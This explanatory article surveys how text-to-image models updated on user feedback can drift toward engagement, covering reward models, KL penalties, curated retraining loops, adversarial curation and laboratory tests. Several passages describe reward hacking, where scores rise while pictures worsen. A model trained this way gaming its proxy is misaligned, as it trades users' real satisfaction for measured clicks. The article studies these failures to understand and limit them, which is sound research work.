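# Image generators updated continuously on user feedback, and the risk of drift toward engagement

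## How an image generator learns from its users

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Its output depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In offline training, a developer sets the weights using data gathered beforehand, tests the result, releases it and leaves it unchanged until the next version. In continuous updating, the developer keeps changing the weights after release, every few hours or days, according to how people react to the pictures the model has just made. Because quick reactions are easier to count than satisfaction, a continuously updated model may drift toward pictures that get clicks and away from the pictures people wanted.

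### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise in small steps. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe a common variety, flow matching, as Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 uses it. Training takes a real picture $x_0$ and a field of random noise $\varepsilon$ and blends them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

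At $t=0$ the blend is the clean picture, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the caption, and predicts $\varepsilon - x_0$, the direction from the picture to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction over many pictures and values of $t$.

Generation reverses this process. The software starts from pure noise, has the network predict the direction, takes a small step against it, and repeats this with the slightly cleaner result. Xu and colleagues use 40 steps when they generate pictures for training. The early steps, where noise still dominates, settle the layout and subject, and later steps fill in detail. The network uses the prompt at every step. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so feedback can favor some pictures over others.

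Suppose the model makes four pictures from one prompt, and they score 2, 3, 3 and 4. The method that Xu and colleagues build on subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update then changes the weights so that the steps that produced the highest-scoring picture become more likely and those that produced the lowest-scoring one become less likely. Because the method only compares pictures within the group, the model moves toward the highest-scoring picture even when all four are bad.

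Feedback of this kind can sharply change what a model draws. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (*DPOK*, 2023) gave the prompt "Four roses" to Stable Diffusion, an older image model, and got pictures related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. They then trained the model to raise a score that is higher for pictures people judge to fit the prompt. The score rose from −0.52 to 1.12, and the pictures showed flowers.

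### Two training sequences

The scores come from explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgment that a user gives deliberately, such as a rating or a choice between two pictures. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgment, such as a click, a download or the time someone spends looking at a picture. Engagement is the general term for measured attention and action of this sort. Implicit feedback is plentiful and easy to collect because users produce it without extra effort, but it is harder to interpret. A long look can mean that the user admires the picture or is checking it for mistakes, such as extra fingers.

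People score pictures too slowly to supply a training run directly, so developers usually train a second network, a reward model, to predict their scores. In the common Bradley–Terry method the reward model assigns each picture a number $r$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers picture A to picture B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

When the reward model gives two images equal scores, it predicts that a user is equally likely to choose either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring image about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

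*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole offline sequence at industrial scale. Its data come from Arena, a website where people compare pictures from two unnamed models, and include about 5 million votes on the output of more than 100 models, cast up to 7 June 2026. The researchers filtered out careless voters and trained a reward model on the remaining votes. They then fine-tuned an existing image model, meaning they trained it further, to score well on the reward model and on automatic checks of whether each picture matched its prompt. Each run lasted 150 updates, with 1,152 fresh pictures per update. After training, the researchers put the result back on Arena, where it scored 69 rating points higher than the model they had started from. The published leaderboard comparison dates from 4 September,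 about three months after the last vote in the training data.

Xu and colleagues follow the same order but train on scores from paid annotators instead of public votes. The annotators rated pictures from 1 to 5, and reward models learned to predict the ratings. The image model was then trained against the reward models and tested on a benchmark and in blind public votes. The researchers preferred absolute scores to pairwise choices because a choice records only which picture is better, not how good either one is; a click carries even less information.

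In continuous updating, the developer releases a version of the model, records what it makes and how people respond, converts the responses into rewards, updates the weights, and runs whatever tests fit into the time available. The developer then releases the updated version and repeats the process with the responses to it. An image service could use clicks and downloads as the responses. The software company Cursor uses this process to update a coding assistant, releasing a new version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

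### What "online" means in a research paper

Many papers on image models use the term "online reinforcement learning", which almost always means on-policy sampling, where the pictures in the training batch come from the current version of the model and not from a stored collection. Readers could easily mistake it for training on live users. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a survey by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), uses the term in the on-policy sense, for methods that refresh their samples.

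Fan and colleagues compared supervised and online training directly. The supervised version learned from 20,000 pictures that the original model had made before training started. The online version also used 20,000 pictures, but the model made them during training, as it changed. An existing reward model scored both sets, and no person judged a picture until the evaluation.

In any such paper, the source of the pictures and the source of the judgments are separate things to check. The survey's table lists Qwen-Image-2.0-RL as "online" because it trains on its own fresh output. But its training is clearly offline in the sense used above, because the human judgments were complete before that training began and the release came after. A system counts as continuously updated only when the judgments also come from current users, in repeated cycles.

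### Four things that feedback can change

A product that "learns what you like" may never touch the model. Feedback can act in four places, with very different consequences.

The first is the shared weights, where a change alters the model for everyone, including people who never gave feedback. Developers often store the change in a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen network. Fan et al. and Ban et al. both do this. If every user receives the same adapter, the effect is the same as changing the model itself.

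An adapter or profile can also belong to one person. The method in *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lets a user steer a picture over several rounds. In one example, the working description of the user's taste changes from "intensity, futuristic, sci-fi" to "romantic, warm, Rome". Drift in a personal adapter or profile can still matter to that user, but it does not affect other users' pictures.

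The prompt is a third place where learning can change what an image generator produces. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) describes a component that rewrites the prompt after an image fails its checks, using stored lessons from earlier tasks. A company could change what all its users see by applying such lessons to everyone's prompts, and it could quickly restore the old behaviour by deleting them.

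Finally, a system can leave generation unchanged and choose among finished pictures. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as making $n$ candidates and returning the one with the highest reward. Selection does not change the model's weights, so, as Ma and colleagues point out, it works only if the model already makes good candidates often enough to find one.

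However, choosing pictures can easily become training. Once the chosen pictures are used as training data, selection changes the shared weights, and theorists have worked out convergence results for this loop. A claim that an image product "adapts to its users" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which of the four parts adapts.

### Proxies, reward hacking and the KL penalty

Clicks and reward model scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the developer wants, which is harder to measure. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as what happens when training on an imperfect proxy makes performance worse by the true goal. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes it for pictures as scores going up while people judge the pictures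 to be worse. This involves no intention, because the update rule strengthens whatever raised the score, regardless of why the score rose.

The usual brake is a cost for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this round of training. The training objective becomes expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$$

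Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is a picture, $r$ is the reward, and $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the distributions of pictures that the current model and the reference model produce. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the current model's pictures. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows large when the current model concentrates on pictures the reference model would rarely produce. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. When $\beta$ is zero, training maximizes the reward alone, and when it is very high, the model barely changes.

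In practice nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a diffusion model, so researchers use substitutes. Fan and colleagues add up the divergence at each denoising step, which gives an upper limit on the divergence between the finished pictures. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method that penalizes the squared difference between the directions the two networks predict.

The penalty helps but does not prevent every fault. When Fan and colleagues removed it, their model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. Ban and colleagues trained with a small KL weight, but their first improved model still repeatedly put garbled lettering into pictures whose prompts had not asked for text, and turned requested illustration styles into cinematic photographs.

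For continuous updating, a great deal depends on which model serves as the reference. A standard calculation gives the best solution of the objective above:

$$p^*(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

In a hypothetical case, the reference model makes quiet landscapes and lurid sunsets equally often, the sunsets score one point higher, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimum is then about 2.7 sunsets for every landscape. If the original model remains the reference, that ratio stays the same however long training continues. If each new release becomes the reference for the next, the ratio multiplies by 2.7 every round, reaching about 22,000 to one after ten rounds. Real training rarely reaches the optimum, and the scores themselves change, but the calculation shows how a penalty can be active in every update without limiting how far the model moves from the original in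 total.

### What changes when the loop closes

Three differences between the two sequences bear on the risk of drift. One is that a continuously updated model produces its own training data. Researchers on prediction have a name for the general situation, performative prediction, in which a deployed model alters the data that later versions learn from. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate it with a bank: a model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost helps to cause the default. The formal version replaces a fixed data distribution with $D(\theta)$, the distribution that appears once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use. The quantity to minimise is then

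$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $z$ is one observation and $\ell$ the model's error on it. The weights appear twice, once in the error and once in the data.

Fybish and Susnjak write about predictive models, so applying their work to image generators is an inference, though a small one. A generator that makes more sunsets collects more reactions to sunsets and none to the watercolours it has stopped making, so later data can't show that some people would have preferred the watercolours. The survey describes a similar loop in which whole populations shrink from one round of training data to the next and, in extreme cases, disappear. Offline training on a pool of votes about a hundred different models has much less of this problem.

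Errors can also compound between reviews. Ban and colleagues found the garbled lettering and the false photographs by stopping after the first stage and examining 205 failures. They then built detectors for those two faults and trained again. A fast loop leaves less time for that work. With an update every five hours, a weekly inspection would come after about 33 versions. Automatic tests can run on each version, but they catch only the faults someone thought to test for. When Xu and colleagues applied the training signal at all 40 denoising steps, reward hacking degraded the pictures within a few iterations. But damage can also be slow to appear. Fybish and Susnjak cite work in which the effects of a feedback loop became visible only after the model had been in use for some time.

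Users may also change in response to the model. They may learn which prompts work, grow used to a style, tire of it, or leave. Departures are a problem for the developer because the next batch of data comes from the people who stayed, who liked the drift or at least tolerated it. Users' reactions can also correct the drift. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish self-fulfilling loops, where a prediction helps bring about its own outcome, from self-negating ones, where people react in a way that prevents it. Viewers who get bored with sunsets and stop clicking on them would push the model back toward variety. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a novelty app and a tool for professional designers.

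### A test for runaway optimisation

Drift by itself is no proof of failure. A model may become more colourful because its users like colour. Runaway optimisation is a narrower charge, and a system has to meet three conditions before it applies:

1. The proxy keeps rising over successive updates.
2. An independent measure of quality or satisfaction stalls or falls over the same updates.
3. Nothing in the loop pulls the model back.

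Independence is crucial to the second condition. A reward model trained on the same clicks would share their bias and probably give the drifted images high scores. Blind comparisons by people outside the feedback loop and surveys of users some weeks later are better evidence. For the third condition, possible restoring forces include a KL penalty tied to a fixed reference, a reviewer with the power to restore an old version, and customers losing interest in the images.

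Ban and colleagues report a case that meets the first two conditions. When they trained an image model on preference scores alone, the reward kept rising while actual quality soon levelled off and then declined. The case did not meet the third condition, because the judgments behind the reward were fixed, no user was reacting to the changing model, and the researchers saved versions along the way and kept the best one. The Pareto-guided paper describes early stopping as a way to halt training before collapse without removing the cause. A live service is updated continuously, so it has no natural point at which to stop.

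## What theory predicts when a model is retrained on the images people choose

The image service Midjourney generates four pictures for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so a developer who uses it trains a model partly on people's taste. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if a developer repeatedly trains each version of a model on users' picks from the version before. Under their assumptions, the average appeal of the pictures keeps rising, and the range of pictures shrinks until only the most appealing kind is left.

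### The curated loop

Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that version $t$ of the model produces picture $x$. In each round the model makes $K$ pictures and a person picks one. Every picture has a reward $r(x)$, a number for its appeal, and the chance that the person picks picture $k$ is

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

For a choice between two pictures, this rule is the Bradley–Terry formula used in reward models. The developer collects many chosen pictures and trains the next version of the model on them. The training data contain no scores and none of the rejected pictures.

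Ferbach and colleagues assume a perfect fit, meaning that the next version reproduces exactly the distribution of the picks. As $K$ grows, the update approaches

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The denominator is the average of $e^r$ over the current model's pictures. A picture whose $e^r$ is 20% above that average becomes 20% more common in the next version. The change is smaller when people choose from fewer pictures. If they choose from $K$ pictures, no picture can become more than $K$ times as common in one round, so with a grid of four, a picture can become at most four times as common.

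The rise in reward follows from averaging $e^r$ over the new distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]} = \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^r)}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]}$$

A variance is never negative, so the average reward cannot fall, and it rises fastest when the pictures differ most in reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for choice sets of any size, each round's gain is at least a fixed multiple of the variance. Rewards have a ceiling, so the total gain is finite and the variance must shrink to zero. At that point, every picture the model still makes has the same reward, the highest that the original model could reach.

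Some variety can survive retraining. If people care only about colour, pictures of brightly coloured cats and dogs have equal rewards and keep their original ratio forever. But any kind of picture with a lower reward eventually disappears, even if the difference is tiny.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They simulated the users with a classifier, a program that labels pictures. In each round the model made 50,000 pictures and the simulated users kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. The later experiments described below also used software in place of real users.

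The second test is closer to a real product. The reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it detected, so it was not designed to favour any class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Clicks could have the same effect if some subjects are easier to recognise in a small preview, even if nobody prefers them.

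### Two styles and an anchor

Even a mild preference can quickly come to dominate a model's output. Suppose a model draws in two styles equally often, and the choice weights $e^r$ are 6 for the favoured style and 5 for the other. People who see one picture of each pick the favoured style 6 times in 11, or 54.5% of the time. When people choose from large sets of images, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of the favoured style by 1.2, so it makes up about 86% of the output after 10 rounds and 99% after 25.

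With grids of four, the favoured style's odds grow about 1.15-fold a round, and it needs about 33 rounds to reach 99%. At Cursor's fastest pace, 25 rounds take just over five days. A real update would move a model only part of the way toward the images people pick, so the example is a better guide to the direction of the drift than to its speed.

Developers can slow the loop by mixing original data into every round. Suppose half of each round's training data is the original even mix of styles and the other half is picks. If the favoured style has share $s$ of the output, its share of the picks is $6s/(5+s)$, and the loop settles where

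$$s = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\frac{6s}{5+s}$$

The solution is about 54.5%, nearly where the unanchored loop stands after a single round.

| Rounds | Favoured style starts at 50% | Favoured style starts at 1% | Starts at 50%, half original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 1.2% | 52.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 5.9% | 54.5% |
| 25 | 99% | 49% | 54.5% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 98.9% | 54.5% |

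In the column that starts at 1%, the favoured style still makes up less than 6% of the output after ten rounds. Someone monitoring the system could reasonably ignore it at that point, but forty rounds later it makes up almost all of the output.

The outcome depends heavily on how much original data each round includes. With 10% instead of half, the favoured style in the example settles at about 77%. If original data make up half of every round and the model fits them, each style keeps at least half of its original share whatever people choose, because the original data alone supply that much.

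Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ in an anchored loop stays above its original level. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the original, but only when picks make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, or less than a quarter for grids of four. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the two-style example settles when picks make up half the data. When they tested the anchor on CIFAR-10, with real photographs making up two thirds of the data, the class proportions stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose a little and then levelled off.

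### Which model the penalty measures from

The KL penalty is another kind of anchor. In the earlier example of landscapes and sunsets, it stopped limiting the total drift once each release became the reference for the next. To see why, rewrite the training objective for any reference $q$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p\;\Big\|\;\frac{q\,e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right), \qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_q[e^{r/\beta}]$$

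The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $p$. The other term is at most zero and equals zero when $p = q\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so this distribution is optimal.

With the original model $p_0$ as a fixed reference, the optimum is therefore the same in every round. When each release becomes the next reference, every round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $t$ rounds the optimum is proportional to

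$$p_0(x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x)/\beta}$$

A single round with the penalty weight cut from $\beta$ to $\beta/t$ would give the same result. The curated loop behaves the same way. After $t$ rounds with large choice sets, its output is proportional to $p_0\,e^{tr}$, which Ferbach and colleagues point out is the optimum of ordinary penalized training from $p_0$ with $\beta = 1/t$. Retraining on picks therefore works like penalized training with $\beta = 1$ and a reference that moves at every release.

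In the two-style example, with $\beta=1$ and a moving reference, the favoured style reaches 99% after 25 rounds instead of staying at 54.5%. The KL divergence between consecutive models never exceeds about 0.004, but after 25 rounds the divergence from the original model is about 0.64, roughly 150 times as large.

Even with a moving reference, the developer can limit the total drift by raising $\beta$ quickly enough. The drift depends on the sum of $1/\beta$ over all rounds. Doubling $\beta$ every round keeps that sum below twice its first term, but the sum grows without limit if $\beta$ stays constant.

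The choice of reference also determines how errors in the reward affect the model. In a live service, the reward changes as new reactions arrive. The optimum depends only on the latest reward if the reference is fixed, but on the sum of all rewards so far if the reference moves. In that sum, random errors partly cancel, but a persistent bias, such as bright pictures getting quicker clicks, builds up.

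### When picks and satisfaction come apart

Rising reward is good news if the picks reflect what people want. Let $v(x)$ be the satisfaction that picture $x$ gives its user in the long run. The same algebra gives its average after one round with a large choice set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[v] = \mathbb{E}_t[v] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(v,\,e^r)}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]}$$

The covariance is positive when the pictures people pick more often also satisfy them more. Satisfaction rises as long as this is true of the pictures the model currently makes, but retraining keeps changing those pictures, so it may stop being true.

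Suppose a model makes broken, quiet and lurid pictures in equal numbers, with choice weights of 1, 5 and 6 and satisfaction scores of 0, 8 and 6 out of ten. Average satisfaction starts at 4.7 and climbs to 6.7 within two rounds, because the broken pictures almost vanish. After that, people are choosing almost entirely between quiet and lurid pictures, and they pick the lurid ones more often. Satisfaction slips to 6.3 by round 10 and 6.0 by round 25, while the average choice weight rises in every round. This meets the first two conditions for runaway optimisation. An early trial would have looked like a success, and a developer who compared only the first version with the last would also call the loop an improvement, because satisfaction is still higher than it was at the start.

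Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a harsher case where a rival company pays people to pick badly. A fraction $\phi$ of users picks according to a hostile reward $\tilde r$, and the rest pick by the genuine reward $r$. Their bounds on the change in average genuine reward depend on $(1-\phi)$ times the variance of $e^r$ and $\phi$ times the covariance of $e^r$ with $e^{\tilde r}$. If the covariance is positive, the genuine reward still rises to its maximum. If it is negative, the proof doesn't establish whether the genuine reward rises or falls. In the two-style example, if 20% of users are hostile and have exactly the opposite taste, the takeover only slows, from 1.2-fold to about 1.1-fold a round.

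Reversing preference labels does far more damage when an attacker chooses which ones to reverse. Wei and Zhang ran the retraining loop on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who liked airplanes best and trucks least. When an algorithm reversed the 20% of labels that would mislead the model most, the model came to generate mainly the classes users liked least. Reversing 20% at random had a weaker and much less predictable effect. Adding real photographs pulled the output back toward the mix of classes in the photographs, but not toward what users preferred. Using old data to limit drift always has this problem, because it restores the old model's tendencies whether or not users liked them.

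### Users who disagree

Ferbach and colleagues give everyone the same taste. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, drop that assumption and get a different result. In their version a random draw decides whose taste governs each pick. Preference $r_1$ applies with probability $q$ and preference $r_2$ with probability $1-q$. With large choice sets the update is

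$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_2}]}\right)$$

The proof assumes that the two groups' favourite pictures do not overlap, that each group scores the other's favourites clearly lower than its own, and that pictures outside both sets make up a smaller share of the output in every round. Under those conditions, the model ends up making both sets of favourites, in proportions close to $q$ and $1-q$, without any original data. Falahati and colleagues show that in the ideal case this split is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise. It maximises the product of the two groups' gains, each raised to the power of that group's weight.

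Tastes must differ clearly because a minority's style can disappear if the minority prefers it only slightly. Suppose one group prefers style A to style B by 6 to 5 and the other group has the reverse preference. Both styles then survive only if each group makes between 5/11 and 6/11 of the picks, or roughly 45% to 55%. With a 60–40 split, the larger group's style slowly takes over the whole output. If the preferences are 6 to 1 instead, both styles survive as long as each group makes at least one pick in seven, and a 60–40 split of picks leads to a stable 64–36 split in the output.

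Experiments by Falahati and colleagues show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, they measured variety by the entropy of the class proportions, which converts to an effective number of classes. Retraining on a single preference left about one class out of ten. Two balanced preferences left about three classes, and five left between five and six. When two preferences were split 70–30, the model again fell to about one class, and at 60–40 it kept about two. In a simpler test with points on a plane, the two groups' favourites merged into one compromise region when they were less than about 2 units apart.

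So disagreement among users preserves only the kinds of images that somebody picks, and the rest of the original variety is still lost. The share $q$ counts picks rather than people, so users who make hundreds of pictures a day count for far more than occasional ones. The theory also assumes that each group's share stays constant, but dissatisfied users of a real product may leave.

### Several models at once

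Image models also learn from one another, because pictures from one service spread over the web and end up in another's training data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two such models with tools from performative prediction. The central idea there is a stable point, a set of weights $\theta^*$ that fits best the very data it gives rise to:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta^*)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

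Retraining does not change a model at a stable point, whether its images are good or bad. If a model draws only lurid sunsets, people can pick only lurid sunsets, so the model fits their picks perfectly and stays as it is. The weights that give the lowest error once the model's effect on its data is taken into account may be quite different from the stable ones.

Repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Zhang and colleagues measure this response with a sensitivity $\varepsilon$, which limits how far the training data can shift for a given change in the weights. They assume that the training loss is smooth and bowl-shaped in the weights, which is not true of large neural networks. If $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the steepness of the bowl, the distance to the stable point shrinks by a constant factor each round. Real data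 lower $\varepsilon$ because they do not react to the model, so the two models together reach a stable point if both are trained on enough real data.

The researchers also find that more human curation makes a single model better liked by its own users, but can make it less liked when some of its training data comes from a second model. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, one model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each model's training data was half real photographs and half curated pictures. The researchers then added 2,000 curated pictures to the warm model's training data, raising the curated share to 60%. This improved the warm model's score with its own users when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered the score when that share was larger.

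Zhang and colleagues also give a worked example with a captioning model and an image model, in which curation in a helpful direction ends up doing harm. The arithmetic is correct, but repeated retraining would never reach the example's stable point, because each round overshoots it by more than the last. The experiment is better evidence, but it applies mainly to developers who train on pictures from the open web, and much less to a service that learns only from its own users' reactions to its own output.

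### Users who change with the model

People's taste may also follow what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe each picture by a list of features $\varphi(x)$ and the users' taste by a list of weights $w_t$, and the reward measures how well the two match. After every round, taste moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way toward the average features of the new model's output (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty):

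$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[\varphi(x)]$$

When the model trains only on picks, it can end up making a single kind of picture, which users have come to prefer. Any kind can take over this way if it starts with a large enough lead in both output and taste. If tastes are fixed, the winner is at least the kind people liked best to begin with, but if tastes move, it may be whichever kind was slightly ahead at launch. Users would still say they were pleased, so satisfaction surveys would be a poorer independent check on the loop than comparisons by people who had never used the service.

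Wei and colleagues simulated this retraining on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds. When the simulated users started with a taste for airplanes, airplanes grew from about 10% of the output to over 95%, and cats took over in the same way when users started with a taste for cats. With 90% real photographs in each round, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. The main runs are weaker evidence about changing tastes than they appear, because taste moved only 1% of the remaining distance per round and so could cover at most 18% of the full distance in 20 rounds. Most of the takeover came from the strong taste the researchers gave the users at the start. They report that the takeover still happened when they changed how fast tastes moved.

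They also prove that enough original data leads to a single end state, whatever the starting point. With the sharp preferences used in the experiments, however, the proof applies only if picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, and even for nearly indifferent users the limit is one sixth. The experiments were stable with picks at 10%, so the evidence that original data stabilizes retraining comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

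The choice of original data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. An even mix of real photographs failed for all four classes when it made up half of the training data, but succeeded at 80%. A mix weighted toward the classes at risk succeeded at only 33%. A developer who knows which styles are becoming less common could therefore protect them with a relatively small share of original data weighted toward those styles.

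Under the rule for how tastes change, users grow fonder of whatever they see and never get bored of it. Wei and colleagues cite studies of AI writing tools to support the claim that people's tastes shift toward what models produce, but those studies provide little evidence about people who look at generated pictures every day.

### Imperfect copying and new prompts

The proofs about the curated loop assume that each new model copies its training distribution perfectly. Real training can fall far short of this. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) repeatedly trained a new diffusion model from scratch on the previous model's output, with no human selection. If each model had copied perfectly, the distribution of images would have stayed the same. With ImageNet-5, a set of varied photographs, the generated images lost most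 of their recognisable objects within five rounds and ended as simple textures and blobs of colour. Handwritten digits, which are much simpler, stayed legible but became repetitive.

Copying errors alone can therefore ruin a model before selection narrows the range of images it produces. But selection may help prevent this, since people rarely choose shapeless images. Wei and Zhang saw no significant loss of picture quality in their curated CIFAR-10 loop. A live service would also adjust an existing model in small steps rather than train a new one from scratch each time, so the ImageNet-5 result is probably a worst case.

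The equations assume that each new model perfectly copies the pictures people pick. Under that assumption, a picture that the original model could never make stays at probability zero however long the loop runs, so the worst outcome is a model that repeats the most clickable pictures the original already made. Real training changes weights that all pictures share, so it can lead to pictures that the original would almost never have made, including the kinds of reward hacking that appear when researchers train image models against a fixed score. The prediction that the loop stops at the best of the original output therefore can't be relied on. The prediction that selection compounds over rounds is still fairly safe, because it requires only that each update moves the model toward the picks.

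Prompts complicate the picture further. The basic equations treat the model's output as one pool, but users of an image generator ask for particular things. The natural extension runs a separate loop for each prompt $c$:

$$p_{t+1}(x\mid c) = p_t(x\mid c)\,\frac{e^{r(x,c)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t(\cdot\mid c)}[e^{r(x,c)}]}$$

Under this version, a request for a watercolour still produces a watercolour, and new requests keep bringing new subjects into the training data. The narrowing happens within each prompt, so everyone who asks for "a dog" gets much the same dog in much the same light. Because prompts share the same weights, a tendency learned on one can also spread to others, as with the unwanted cinematic photographs that Ban and colleagues found. Users may also change their prompts to suit the model, as some Midjourney users do, which could restore variety or reduce it further. To detect narrowing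 within prompts, a developer would have to give successive versions of the model the same prompt many times and compare how much the pictures vary, because counting the subjects in a service's total output would miss it.

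## Laboratory tests of training an image model against a fixed score

In most laboratory tests, researchers replace the users with a scoring network whose weights are fixed, then train an image model to produce pictures that score higher. Unlike the equations for the curated loop, these tests involve real training on full-sized models. The score can rise while the pictures get worse, and the kind of damage depends on which score is used. The usual remedies help, but they often reduce the improvement or require extra data.

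### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a program that takes a series of actions and receives a reward for the result, as in a board game. It applies to a diffusion model if each denoising step counts as an action. At step $t$ the model takes a noisy picture $x_t$ and a prompt $c$ and samples a slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$ from a probability distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. Only the finished picture $x_0$ receives a reward, $r(x_0,c)$.

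Fan and colleagues used this idea in DPOK in 2023. Leaving out the KL penalty, their update changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make one of the steps more likely. Multiplying by the reward strengthens the steps that led to high-scoring pictures. The calculation uses only the value of the reward, so a click would work as well as the output of a network. But it gives every step equal credit for the finished picture, including steps that contributed nothing, so it needs many pictures to estimate reliably how the weights should change.

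Current work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that became popular for training language models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, describe the version for flow models. For each prompt the model makes a group of pictures, 16 in their runs, and each picture receives an advantage $A$, which is its reward rescaled against the group as in the earlier example of four pictures. For each step, the method then compares the new probability with the old one:

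$$\rho = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

Training maximises the average of $\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$, often with a KL penalty subtracted. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, making a good step more than 20% more likely does not increase this quantity further. The limit resets with each batch, which starts from the updated model, so many small changes can add up to a large one.

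In a flow model, the starting noise normally determines the picture completely, so the later steps have no probabilities for training to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO, the method that Mao and colleagues build on, therefore adds fresh random noise during the steps. To save computing time, Mao and colleagues make each training picture in only 10 steps and train on two of those steps, chosen at random from the noisier half.

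### What each reward did to the pictures

Hong and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of rewards. They trained versions of Janus-Pro with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Janus-Pro builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of three rewards or a combination of two. HPS is a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Grounding DINO is an object detector that gives a high score when it finds the objects named in the prompt. ORM is a language model that can read pictures, fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

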